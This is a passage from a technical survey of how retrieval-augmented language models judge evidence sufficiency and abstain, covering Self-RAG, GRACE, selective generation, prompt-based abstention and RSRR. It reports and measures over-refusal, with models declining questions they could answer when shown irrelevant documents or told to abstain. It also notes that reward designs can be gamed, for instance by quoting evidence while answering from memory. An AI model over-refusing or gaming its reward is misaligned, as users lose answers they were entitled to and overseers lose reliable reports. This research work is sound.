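To get training labels, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 make each kind of judgement on roughly 4,000 to 19,000 examples. They checked 20 of each kind by hand and agreed with 90% of the support labels and 95% of the relevance labels. They then trained a Llama 2 7B model, the critic, to reproduce the labels. It matched 93.5% of GPT-4's support labels but only 80.2% of its relevance labels.

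The critic next annotated about 146,000 existing pairs of requests and responses. When it judged that a sentence needed outside information, a search retrieved passages, and the critic labelled how relevant each passage was and how well it supported the sentence. Asai and colleagues inserted the highest-ranked passage that was relevant and gave at least partial support, along with its tokens. The generator, the model that answers users, learned to predict the text and the tokens together through ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

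If no passage qualified, they inserted one at random and left the sentence unchanged. In one training example, about a manager delegating tasks, a passage about a kind of planning workshop is marked with the token "irrelevant" and followed by a confident sentence about what the team's graphic designer might do. The generator thus learned to label a passage irrelevant and write the sentence anyway. Joren and colleagues' training data probably had a similar flaw, since many examples whose context lacked the answer still had an answer as the target.

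### One passage through the tokens

Take a simpler version of the railway question, which asks when the British Railways Board closed. One retrieved passage says that the board operated from 1963 to 2001. The generator first predicts that retrieval would help. Given the passage, it predicts "relevant", writes "It closed in 2001" and predicts "fully supported". It also processes every other passage separately, which produces several candidate sentences. Each candidate gets the score

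p(sentence) + s_rel + s_sup + 0.5 s_use.

Here s_rel is the probability of the "relevant" token, and s_sup is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported". The usefulness score s_use runs from −1 to 1. The table uses invented probabilities and sets s_use to 0.8 for every candidate. It omits the first term, which is assumed to be equal for all three.

| Passage | s_rel | Sentence | s_sup | Total |
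|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board's history | 0.95 | "It closed in 2001." | 0.80 + 0.15/2 = 0.875 | 2.23 |
| Blake's career | 0.10 | "It closed in 1997." | 0.05 + 0.10/2 = 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Dahl's novels | 0.05 | "It closed in 1999." | 0.02 + 0.06/2 = 0.05 | 0.50 |

With all three passages, "2001" scores much higher than the other candidates. If the search misses the board's history, the procedure picks "1997", with a score of 0.60, because it always picks the best candidate, however bad it is.

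### From "no support" to an abstention

Asai and colleagues trained Self-RAG to judge whether retrieved passages support its output, not to abstain. They also describe a stricter option that discards any sentence the model marks with an undesirable token, such as "no support". If this removes every candidate, the system has nothing to show the user, so it also needs an abstention response for that case.

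The system also needs a cut-off. *SURE-RAG* (2026) sorts answers into supported, refuted and insufficient, and treats only supported answers as safe to give. It then measures how many of the answers above a chosen cut-off are unsafe. In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.5 on s_sup would keep "2001" and make the model abstain in the other case. The usefulness score shouldn't count towards the cut-off, since a made-up year can look helpful. A developer would have to choose the cut-off using contexts with and without the answer, or the system might abstain too often.

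The model can also judge the passages as a group. In the original railway question, one passage names the publisher and another gives its dates. Neither fully supports the answer alone, so a filter that checks one passage at a time could cause the model to refuse the question, even though the passages answer it together.

None of Self-RAG's six tests rewards abstention, so its published results don't measure any of this, but they do show that the tokens helped ground answers in the passages. On ASQA, 66.9% of the 7B model's citations were good, compared with 5.0% for a Llama 2 7B model with the same training data but no tokens or passages. When Self-RAG answered questions correctly in two trivia datasets, the answer was missing from the passages only 2% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for three other models.

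The ablations, which used smaller training sets, support the same conclusion. Training without the critic's tokens made the model much worse, and leaving support out of the ranking hurt results on ASQA. Giving support more weight improved citations but made the text less fluent.

The judgements can also be wrong. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG answered Sam Harris and marked the answer "fully supported", but the passage was about Harris's *Lying*, a different book. An abstention rule based on the support token would have accepted this answer.

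### Later uses of written judgements

More recent methods often replace the tokens with ordinary text and have the model judge its evidence before answering. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), the model reasons about conflicting documents in three stages before it answers, and must decide whether the remaining evidence is sufficient. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) keeps the older order and lets the model reflect once after answering.

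Search agents use the judgement differently, since they can search again when they find their evidence insufficient. *SoK* (2026), an overview of such agents, warns that they may be overconfident in judging their own work, or may keep rewording a query that returns the same unhelpful documents. *S2G-RAG* (2026) reports a cautious judge. On HotpotQA, its false-positive rate was 6.44%, but it called 31.60% of sufficient contexts insufficient. This second kind of mistake usually leads an agent to run an unnecessary search, whereas a model with only one set of documents would withhold an answer from the user.

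*REIN* (2026) gives the judgement its own reward. The model drafts a conclusion, then writes a reflection on whether its reasoning supports that conclusion. It earns one reward if the reflection matches whether the draft was correct, and another for saying "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge. This trains the model to predict whether it is right, so lucky guesses can still distort the training. GRACE avoids this by basing the reward for the judgement on the documents.

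### How GRACE builds its contexts

GRACE needs questions for which annotators have marked the supporting passages. It runs five retrieval methods on each question: keyword search, an embedding model that matches by meaning, the same model with a second ranking step, random selection, and an "oracle" that supplies the marked passages. For each method, it randomly assigns sufficient contexts to half of the questions and insufficient contexts to the other half. It makes a new split each time, so the same question can appear in both forms.

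To make a context sufficient, they replace the lowest-ranked passages with any supporting passages that are missing. To make one insufficient, they replace all the supporting passages with distractors and keep the rest of the list in order. The different retrieval methods produce distractors that range from off-topic to very close to the question. This should make it harder for the model to succeed using only the topic check that misled Abdumalikov and colleagues' T5 model.

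A model can still infer the label from how a list was edited. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* warns that removing evidence may leave cues in word overlap or position. GRACE always adds missing support at the bottom of the list. However, GRACE's test contexts are the unedited passages that the search returned, so a model that had learned to rely on this position cue would gain little from it in the test.

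### Two paths and a staged reward

After some reasoning, the model must choose between two output formats. On the evidence path, it quotes the sentences it relies on and then answers. On the memory path, it signals that the documents are insufficient, recalls what it can, and gives a best-effort answer or says it doesn't know. The reward has four levels.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | 0 |
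| Valid format, wrong path | 0.5 |
| Memory path, and the context is insufficient | 1.5 |
| Evidence path, and the context is sufficient | 1.5 + C |

The content score C is a weighted sum of how closely the quoted sentences match the marked evidence and how closely the answer matches the known answer. On the memory path, the answer doesn't affect the reward. If the documents give no closing date, the model earns 1.5 on that path whether it answers 2001, 1997 or "unknown". On the evidence path, it earns only 0.5 for answering 2001, even though that year is correct.

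The content score makes the reward lean towards the evidence path. Let q be the model's estimate of the chance that the context is sufficient. The average rewards are

evidence path: q(1.5 + C) + (1 − q)0.5 = 0.5 + q(1 + C),

memory path: q(0.5) + (1 − q)1.5 = 1.5 − q.

The evidence path pays more when

q > 1 / (2 + C).

With a content score of 1, the threshold is one third, so a model that estimates only a 40% chance that the context is sufficient should still answer as if it were. With a content score of 0, the threshold is one half. Adding a bonus for correctly declaring insufficiency, equal to the typical content score, would bring the threshold back to about one half.

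The training algorithm may cancel much of this lean toward answering. GRACE uses a variant of GRPO that, like GRPO, divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose half the responses in a group answer and half abstain. If the context is sufficient and every content score is 1, answering earns 2.5 and abstaining earns 0.5. If the context is insufficient, answering earns 0.5 and abstaining earns 1.5. After rescaling, the better choice has an advantage of +1 and the worse choice −1 in both cases, so the larger reward for a good answer no longer counts for more. The trained model may therefore not follow the one-third threshold, which is calculated from the rewards alone.

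### What GRACE changed

The developers tested GRACE on QASPER, which has questions about scientific papers, and on HotpotQA, with three retrieved passages per question. In the table, "correct" is the share of answerable questions with a correct answer, and "flagged" is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model signalled that the evidence was insufficient. Another language model judged both.

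| | QASPER: correct / flagged | HotpotQA: correct / flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | 78.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 60.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised | 62.3% / 67.3% | 84.1% / 44.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, GRACE | 74.3% / 74.9% | 91.6% / 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 70.6% / 30.7% | 27.4% / 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 62.8% / 63.0% | 87.5% / 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 70.1% / 74.5% | 88.9% / 44.6% |

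On QASPER, GRACE clearly helped both models. The share of insufficient contexts that Qwen3 flagged rose by 33 points, while its share of correct answers fell by less than five points. The gain on HotpotQA was much smaller. Qwen3 flagged 135 of the 204 insufficient contexts instead of 124, a difference that could be due to chance in a single training run. Llama did slightly worse with GRACE than with supervised training on the same contexts.

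On HotpotQA, GRACE errs towards answering. Qwen3 failed to flag a third of the insufficient contexts, but got fewer than 9% of the answerable questions wrong for any reason. The reward may have caused this, or the model may not have learned to flag partial evidence. HotpotQA questions need two passages, and the insufficient contexts used in training contained neither, whereas a real search often finds one.

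The supervised models also had to state whether the evidence was sufficient, yet on HotpotQA, Qwen3 did worse on both measures with supervised training than with prompting. Training a model to state a judgement therefore doesn't ensure that the judgement is good. GRACE suggests that the supervised targets may have failed because they contained no reasoning. No experiment removes only the choice of path, so it's unclear how much of GRACE's gain comes from the explicit judgement.

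The ablations on HotpotQA vary the data and the content score:

| Qwen3 4B | Correct | Flagged | Overlap with marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% | 70.4 |
| Simple contexts: only support, or only distractors | 91.2% | 59.8% | 45.4 |
| One retrieval method | 89.5% | 62.3% | 59.7 |
| Unedited search results | 92.2% | 67.2% | 62.6 |
| Equal weights in the content score | 89.2% | 56.4% | 60.8 |
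| Exact matches only in the content score | 92.6% | 62.8% | 21.8 |

Varied distractors seem to help, although the differences in flagging are again small. Editing the search results improved the overlap with the marked evidence, but not correct answers or flagging. With an unfamiliar retriever, GRACE flagged 64.7%, only slightly more than the 62.3% flagged by the version without editing. Changing the weights in the content score had the largest effect on flagging, perhaps because the weights also change the reward for the evidence path.

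GRACE also reports that training carries over to another dataset. Training on QASPER's scientific papers did little damage on HotpotQA, but it gave no clear benefit over putting three examples in the untrained model's prompt. With the main retriever, the trained model answered 90.9% of the answerable HotpotQA questions correctly and flagged 59.3% of the insufficient contexts, compared with 89.5% and 60.8% for the prompted model. The trained model flagged slightly more insufficient contexts with keyword search (60.1% against 57.2%) and fewer with reranked search (55.2% against 59.8%).

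### An answer with a warning

On unanswerable questions, GRACE's evaluation counts a best-effort guess with a warning as a success, even if the guess is wrong. This isn't abstention if abstention means giving no answer. If the model answers without a warning, the evaluation counts that as a failure, even when the answer is correct.

GRACE can flag a context as insufficient and still guess, so its flagged rate is hard to compare with the correct abstention rates of other methods. Suppose it flags 66 of 100 insufficient contexts and offers a guess in 40 of those. Its flagged rate is 66%, but it has abstained on only 26 questions. Under Li and colleagues' test, its unsupported-answer rate would be 74%, not the 34% implied by the flagged rate. The GRACE results don't show how often the model guessed after a warning. In the published examples, Qwen3 recalls a correct answer and Llama says "unknown".

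On answerable questions, GRACE's evaluation scores only the answer, so adding a warning doesn't lower the score. A model that answered well and attached a warning to every response could therefore score highly on both answerable and unanswerable questions, even though its warnings would give the user no information about the evidence. GRACE doesn't seem to produce this behavior. On HotpotQA, Qwen3's judgments of sufficiency were correct 83.7% of the time, averaged over retrieval methods, and a model that always warned would score far lower.

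A trivia game could show the guess along with the warning, while a bank could hide everything after the warning. The bank's customers would then see a true abstention, and the flagged rate would be the correct abstention rate. The same trained model could serve both uses because the judgement is separate from the answer.

A single warning works poorly when the documents answer only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions where a model should answer some parts and abstain on others. For the half-complete railway context, a good response would name the British Railways Board as the publisher and say that the documents don't give its closing date. GRACE's choice of path can't express this kind of partial answer, but Self-RAG's tokens apply to each sentence separately.

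### Does the judgement control the answer?

A model can state a judgement and still produce an answer that conflicts with it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that a model's stated reasoning need not determine its answer. For example, in a biography of the businessman Rory Tapner, Self-RAG wrote that he had been chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010. According to the retrieved passage, Tapner had stepped down in 2015. Self-RAG correctly marked its own sentence as contradicted but left it in the output.

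In GRACE the judgement comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer. But the reward scores the quoted evidence and the answer separately and adds the scores, so a model could quote the right sentence, answer from memory and earn full credit for both. In the ablation with exact matches, overlap with the marked evidence fell from 70.4 to 21.8 while correct answers rose by a point, which suggests that the quotes and the answers are only loosely connected. The low overlap doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence, because it may have quoted too much text or a different valid sentence, but its answers didn't depend on quoting the marked sentences closely.

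Researchers could test directly whether the judgement controls the answer by changing the judgement while keeping the documents the same. They would force the model onto the memory path when the context is sufficient, and onto the evidence path when it isn't. If forcing the evidence path makes the model invent a year it would otherwise have withheld, the judgement does control the answer. An unchanged answer would suggest that the judgement is closer to a label with little effect on what the model says.

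Developers can also use software to enforce a model's decision to abstain. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) has models record "answer" or "abstain" in a separate field from the answer text. A program then withholds the text whenever the model records "abstain", regardless of what the text contains. When measuring such a system, it helps to count the model's own abstentions separately from those a rule imposed, as *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* does.

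However, enforcement can't correct a bad judgement, and a model judging the evidence as a whole can easily miss one absent fact. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) proposes a stricter check called Certify. It treats the question as a set of required facts, linked by rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and applies the rules to the facts stated in the documents until they produce nothing new. Certify counts the context as sufficient only if this yields the answer. For the railway question, the rule would need both the publisher's name and its closing date. If the date were missing, Certify would identify it as the next fact to search for.

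## Leaving the decision to a prompt or a separate filter

Certify does its checking outside the model that writes the answer. Some researchers would move the whole decision to abstain out of that model, into a separate filter or the prompt, and leave the model unchanged.

### The case against training the answering model

Many developers can't train the model they use. Companies that sell access to closed models may let customers fine-tune on their own examples, but *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* points out that customers can't choose the training objective, which rules out a custom reward like TruthRL's. A developer who does train a model to abstain has to repeat the work when moving to a newer model, and later training for another purpose can weaken the behaviour.

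A filter works with any model, and an operator can change its threshold after deployment. Joren and colleagues give the examples of a medical system, which needs strict accuracy, and creative writing, where users want as many responses as possible. A filter also doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make the answers themselves worse. Joren and colleagues' attempt to train Mistral 7B to abstain reduced the number of correct answers it gave.

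A further objection is that a model trained on whether its answers were right may learn the limits of its own knowledge and nothing about the documents. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* supports this with NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have memorized. Four methods that judge the evidence from a generated answer ranked the sufficient context above the insufficient one only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A filter that used only the question and the documents did so 77.3% of the time.

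The objection applies to R-Tuning and TruthRL but not to Trust-Align, RBA or GRACE, which take their training targets from the documents. The four methods in the NeoQA test used an untrained model of 1.5 billion parameters, so their failure is weak evidence of what training can do.

### Selective generation

The simplest filter would block every answer whose context an automatic rater rates as insufficient. Joren and colleagues rejected this because strong models correctly answer 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. The model may have learned the answer in training, the question may allow only yes or no, so a guess can be right, or a passage may supply the one link the model lacked.

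Their alternative, selective generation, combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. To measure an open model's confidence, they sample 20 answers and ask the model five times whether the answer is right. Because that many calls to a closed model would be expensive, they instead ask it for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and keep the more likely one. The sufficiency label comes from FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model trained to grade text. FLAMe processes the documents in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the context sufficient if any single chunk is sufficient, so it can miss support that is split between chunks.

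Logistic regression turns the two signals into one score:

score = σ(b + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficiency),

where sufficiency is 1 or 0 and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Joren and colleagues fit the weights to predict which answers are wrong, so the score can be read as an estimated chance that the answer is right. The system abstains when the score is below a threshold. The table applies this to the railway question with invented confidences and weights (b = −2, w₁ = 3, w₂ = 1.2).

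| Context | Answer | Confidence | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | "2001" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Publisher named, closing date missing | "2001", from memory | 0.9 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Full context, misread | "1997" | 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Distractors only | "1997" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |

The misreading is natural because the passage also says that the board ran most British railway services until 1997. At a threshold of 0.5, the system gives three answers, two of them right. Raising the threshold to 0.65 blocks the misreading and leaves two answers, both right. At 0.8, the system also withholds the correct answer from memory. So a higher threshold lowers coverage and usually raises precision.

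The filter accepts some answers that the model gives from memory, because its weights are fitted to predict whether an answer is correct, not whether the retrieved documents support it. A bank that wanted only answers supported by those documents would also have to require a sufficiency label of 1.

Joren and colleagues compared their score, which combines confidence with a sufficiency label, with a threshold on confidence alone. At the same coverage, adding the label raised precision by up to 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B in the highest-precision range and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, the fitted weight on the label was zero, so the label made no difference. The label often improved on confidence alone, but the comparison didn't include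 a model trained to abstain.

### Instructions to abstain

A prompt takes even fewer resources than a filter. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (August 2026) tests how well prompting works on three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, without additional training. It pairs each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA with four different contexts.

| Condition | The five passages | Expected response |
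|---|---|---|
| Supportive | supporting passages only, repeated to fill five places | answer |
| Degraded | supporting passages in three places, two distractors | answer |
| Missing | five distractors | abstain |
| Misleading | one supporting passage edited to give a wrong answer, four distractors | abstain |

The edit replaces a name with another of the same type or changes a number. For the railway question, the edited text might say that the board operated from 1963 to 2011. A clean edit was possible for 532 of the questions.

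The study compares five policies. The basic prompt tells the model to answer using only the context. A second prompt adds that it should abstain if the context doesn't contain enough information, and a third asks it to reason about this step by step before deciding. The other two policies start from the second prompt, then ask the model to answer the question from memory, without documents. Under the "conflict check", the system abstains if the two answers differ. Under the "contradiction check", a separate model looks for passages that contradict the answer from memory. Both checks keep the answer from the context if the model isn't confident in its memory.

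The table shows how often the models answered, averaged over models and datasets.

| Policy | Missing | Misleading | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Conflict check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Contradiction check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

With the instruction to abstain, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered over 40% of the time when it was misleading. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. Asking the models for reasoning hardly helped. The checks against memory caught many more of the planted errors, but they also removed a large share of the answers to answerable questions.

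In a sense the models followed the prompt, which was to judge whether the context has enough information. By Joren and colleagues' definition, a context with a false closing date does have enough, so a filter that relied only on a sufficiency label would let the answer through.

The good result for missing evidence doesn't hold everywhere either. The 12 models in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* often answered without sufficient evidence despite a similar instruction, and they also refused up to 29.7% of questions with sufficient evidence. Many of the insufficient contexts in that test were near misses, such as those that lacked one of two necessary passages. The prompting study removed all the supporting passages and made the model record its decision before writing an answer, which may also have helped. But removing all the support isn't always enough. When Li and colleagues removed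 it and instructed Qwen3-8B to abstain, the model answered 7% to 17% of the multi-hop questions but 99.61% of those from TriviaQA.

Nor is the problem confined to small models, as the low multi-document scores in *RefusalBench* show.

### Over-refusal when every document is irrelevant

An instruction to abstain can also make a model too cautious. In the prompting study, adding one removed 378 answers in the supportive condition, 45.8% of which had been correct.

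*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A model told to answer only from its context abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages. Without documents, and with a different instruction, it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. For example, it could answer without documents that Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it replied "Not enough information" when the search missed the relevant page. That reply is correct if the model may use only the documents, but it is over-refusal if the model may also answer from memory.

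In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) take the second view. They tested Llama in English and Qwen in Chinese on questions that each need one fact. They first had the model answer each question repeatedly without documents, and used those answers to sort the questions by how well the model knew the answer. They then added documents, ten in most tests, and varied how many were useful.

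They first examined calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Their measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence (0 to 1) and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. They tried nine ways of estimating confidence. One was the share of 16 sampled answers that matched the most common answer. With that estimate, Llama's Brier score on English questions was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant documents and 0.026 when one of the ten was useful. Confidence was least reliable when the evidence was missing, which is a problem for filters that rely on it.

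Irrelevant documents also caused over-refusal. Qwen2.5 7B refused none of the questions it knew when it was given no documents, but with ten irrelevant documents it refused 35.5% of those questions and answered another 50.0% wrongly.

### Two kinds of refusal training

Zhou and colleagues then compared R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can't answer from memory, with in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents into the training prompts. They tried four versions of in-context fine-tuning. The first used only irrelevant documents, and the target was the correct answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" otherwise. The second used only useful documents, and the third mixed useful and irrelevant ones. In both, the target was always the correct answer. The fourth combined the training examples from the first and third.

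In the table, overall accuracy counts correct answers and proper refusals. All columns except the last are for ten irrelevant documents.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Known questions refused | Known questions answered wrongly | Brier score | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy, one useful document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 35.5% | 50.0% | 0.325 | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| R-Tuning | 67.8% | 18.4% | 0.408 | 45.7% | 83.0% |
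| In-context: irrelevant | 27.0% | 15.8% | 0.216 | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| In-context: useful | 0% | 34.2% | 0.204 | 40.0% | 82.7% |
| In-context: mixed | 0% | 30.9% | 0.189 | 43.0% | 82.0% |
| In-context: combined | 2.0% | 29.6% | 0.217 | 46.0% | 82.7% |

R-Tuning nearly doubled over-refusal. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it taught the model to refuse based on its internal state without teaching it to resist noisy documents. In-context fine-tuning with irrelevant documents reduced over-refusal and more than doubled overall accuracy.

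Models that were better at refusing were not reliably better calibrated. R-Tuning raised the F1 score for refusals from 0.341 to 0.579, but its Brier score got worse. The best-calibrated model, which was trained on mixed documents, never refused.

It didn't reliably improve accuracy either. When one document was useful, the model without refusal training did best, and the model trained only on irrelevant documents did worst, 7.6 points behind. That model had learned to refuse what it didn't remember, and it refused 23% of questions even though a document gave the answer. Its training had never included a useful document. RBA's supported contexts guard against such refusals. Zhou and colleagues' combined version did include useful documents, but it refused only 6% of questions when every document was irrelevant. They hadn't found a training mixture that kept both abilities.

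### Adding an uncertainty estimate to a trained model

Zhou and colleagues next tried leaving part of the decision to a threshold. The simple version refuses whenever the model's uncertainty is too high. Their two-stage version also measures uncertainty without the documents, and uses the difference

ΔU = U(with documents) − U(without documents)

to decide which source to trust. Suppose the model consistently answers "2001" to the railway question without documents, but gives scattered answers when it sees the distractors. The system should then use the answer from memory. If the answers are scattered without documents and agree with them, it should use the documents. The refusal threshold applies only if neither source seems to supply the answer. Zhou and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate development set.

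The table gives overall accuracy with ten irrelevant documents, followed by the share of known questions that the system refused.

| Training | No threshold | Simple threshold | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 29.0% / 35.5% | 43.7% / 77.0% | 52.3% / 28.2% |
| In-context: irrelevant | 62.0% / 27.0% | 67.3% / 46.2% | 72.9% / 17.6% |
| In-context: useful | 40.0% / 0% | 68.3% / 24.3% | 69.7% / 10.6% |

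Training alone (62.0%) did better than the two-stage threshold alone (52.3%), and the two together did best (72.9%). The model trained on useful documents never refused by itself, but a simple threshold brought it to 68.3%, slightly above the model trained to refuse. For a system with a threshold, then, training that makes confidence more reliable may help as much as training in refusal.

The test favours the two-stage method because every document was irrelevant, so answering from memory was always right when the model knew the answer. With real search results, the system would also have to recognise when the documents are better than its memory. A bank that forbids answers from memory couldn't use the method in this form.

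### The reply from those who favour training

Filters can require a lot of extra computation. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that running a 24-billion-parameter rater beside a much smaller answering model adds significant overhead, which is why they tried fine-tuning. The two-stage method generates answers both with and without documents, for a total of 32 per question if each uncertainty estimate uses 16 samples. A model trained with RBA generates one response and needs no other model to decide whether to abstain.

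RINSE, the filter proposed in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, is designed to run quickly. It adds up three scores: whether the documents cover each part of the question, whether any passage seems to contain an answer, and whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model's internal state resembles its state when the passages together are sufficient. It runs before the answering model and typically takes 36.5 milliseconds, less than any of the 12 answering models needs for a short answer. Across six datasets, RINSE ranked the sufficient context above the insufficient one 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for GPT-6 Luna using Joren and colleagues' rating prompt.

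When used as a gate, RINSE helped less than this suggests. Placed in front of the 12 models, it reduced the share of questions answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. It saved 13.3% of the generation time. One likely reason it didn't help more is that ranking two contexts from the same example is easier than finding one threshold that works for all questions. The drop on answerable questions also qualifies the claim that a filter leaves the model's ability intact, because users lose answers even though the weights don't change.

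A filter also inherits the errors of whatever supplies its labels. On Joren and colleagues' 115 examples, FLAMe agreed with the human label 87.8% of the time, and about 15% of the contexts it labeled sufficient were insufficient. Trained models can inherit such errors too if an automatic rater labels their training data. A filter that does well on one test may also do poorly on another. The verifier in *SURE-RAG* scored 0.91 on its own benchmark, against 0.73 for GPT-4o. On HaluBench, which tests for hallucinations more generally, GPT-4o was far better at detecting unsafe answers (0.74 against 0.33).

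Training may also make confidence a better signal for filters. With a confidence threshold that kept errors to 10%, Li and colleagues' answer-only model could cover 1.33% of the test cases, while their RBA model could cover 86.96%.

### Where the approaches compete and combine

A developer using a closed model will usually have to choose between a prompt and a filter. Training is an alternative to filtering mainly when the developer controls the model's weights and wants it to abstain when evidence is missing. Zhou and colleagues' results favour training in that case, but they come from one model and from contexts that were all irrelevant. A fairer comparison would use the same real search results for a trained model and a filtered one, adjust both to attempt the same share of questions, and count how many unanswerable questions each still answers.

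The approaches work well together because an operator could train the model once on both supported and unsupported contexts, then adjust a threshold for each use. The operator would need to refit the threshold after each round of training, since training changes what a given level of confidence means. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* suggests also using a filter's score as part of the training reward. This would give methods like TruthRL information they lack about the documents, but it would also train the filter's mistakes into the model.

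Misleading documents need a different kind of check. In the prompting study, comparing the answer with the model's own memory rejected too many good answers, and it can't help when the memory contains the same error. Checking the answer against a second, independent search might work better, but the study left that for future work.

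## Whether training improves judgement or only makes models answer less

An operator can make a filtered system abstain more often by raising its threshold. Training may likewise only make the model abstain more often, or it may teach the model to tell sufficient context from insufficient context, so that it can abstain without giving up many good answers.

### A score and a moving threshold

Suppose a model scores each context from 1 to 5 for how well it seems to answer the question, and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. Real models have no explicit score, but the probability they assign to abstaining plays a similar role. The table shows how many of 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions get each score before and after an invented model's judgement improves.

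| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, original judgement | 3 | 7 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| Unanswerable, original judgement | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Answerable, better judgement | 1 | 3 | 6 | 20 | 70 |
| Unanswerable, better judgement | 60 | 25 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

Each threshold then gives an attempt rate and a correct abstention rate.

| Lowest score that gets an answer | Original judgement: attempted / correctly abstained | Better judgement: attempted / correctly abstained |
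|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% / 35% | 99% / 60% |
| 3 | 90% / 60% | 96% / 85% |
| 4 | 75% / 80% | 90% / 95% |
| 5 | 50% / 95% | 70% / 99% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 increases the original model's correct abstention rate from 35% to 80% and lowers its attempt rate by 22 percentage points, but doesn't change its judgement. At an attempt rate of 90%, the original model correctly abstains 60% of the time and the improved model 95%.

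A before-and-after comparison therefore shows a clear improvement only when neither rate falls. Adding retrieved documents raised both rates in 33 of the 40 configurations that Thakur and colleagues tested, whereas abstention training usually raises one and lowers the other.

In that case it helps to work out what random dropping would achieve. If a model has attempt rate a and correct abstention rate c, and it drops answers at random until its attempt rate is a′, its new correct abstention rate is

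c′ = 1 − (1 − c) × a′/a.

If a model starts with an attempt rate of 97% and a correct abstention rate of 35%, randomly dropping answers until the attempt rate falls to 75% raises the correct abstention rate to 50%. The higher threshold raises it to 80% because it drops the answers with the lowest scores. So a trained model that beats random dropping has some judgement, but it may have had all of it before training.

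### RSRR: a reward for relevant reasoning

Rajapakse and de Rijke tried to train models to refuse without over-refusing. Their method, Reward Shaping for Refusal and Reasoning (RSRR), uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Unlike GRPO, PPO compares a response's reward with an estimate from an extra output layer on the model. The model has to write its reasoning and answer inside specified tags, and the reward has four main terms.

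| Term | What it scores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | the reasoning, compared with the most relevant single document | difference between two ranking scores |
| Quality | fluency, coherence and helpfulness, according to a separate reward model | that model's score × 0.8 |
| Correctness | a match with the known answer, or with the refusal marker if the evidence is missing | ±3 early in training, rising to ±7 |
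| Format | use of the required tags | ±1 |

There is also a deduction of 2 for a response that doesn't end properly, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The relevance term is

R_rel = Rel(q, r) − max Rel(q, d),

where Rel is a ranking model's score for how relevant a text is to the question q, r is the reasoning, and the maximum is over the documents d. In the railway question, one passage names the publisher and another gives its dates. Reasoning that joins the two should score higher than either passage alone.

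The correctness term has a threshold of its own. Let s be the chance that the evidence is sufficient, and p the chance that the model answers correctly when it is. Answering earns 2sp − 1 on average, in units of the correctness reward, and refusing earns 1 − 2s. Answering is better when

s > 1 / (1 + p).

To maximise its reward, a model that always answers correctly when the evidence is sufficient should answer whenever the probability of sufficient evidence is above one half. A model that is right only half the time when the evidence is sufficient should answer only when that probability is above two thirds. The reward therefore encourages a weak model to refuse even when the evidence is probably sufficient.

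The training questions came from BeerQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia passages. Rajapakse and de Rijke made three versions of the contexts: one with only the supporting documents, one with distractors added, and one with only distractors. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for about 2,090 updates, once with all the reward terms and once without the relevance term ("plain PPO").

### What RSRR changed

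The tests covered BeerQA, two biomedical datasets (BioASQ and PubMedQA) and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require reasoning steps that the questions don't state. The table gives averages over the four datasets. Where it shows two figures, the first is for contexts with only supporting documents and the second is for contexts with added distractors.

| Llama 3.2 3B | Correct abstention | Wrongful refusals | Correct answers |
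|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.7% | 9.9% / 17.0% | 43.1% / 40.0% |
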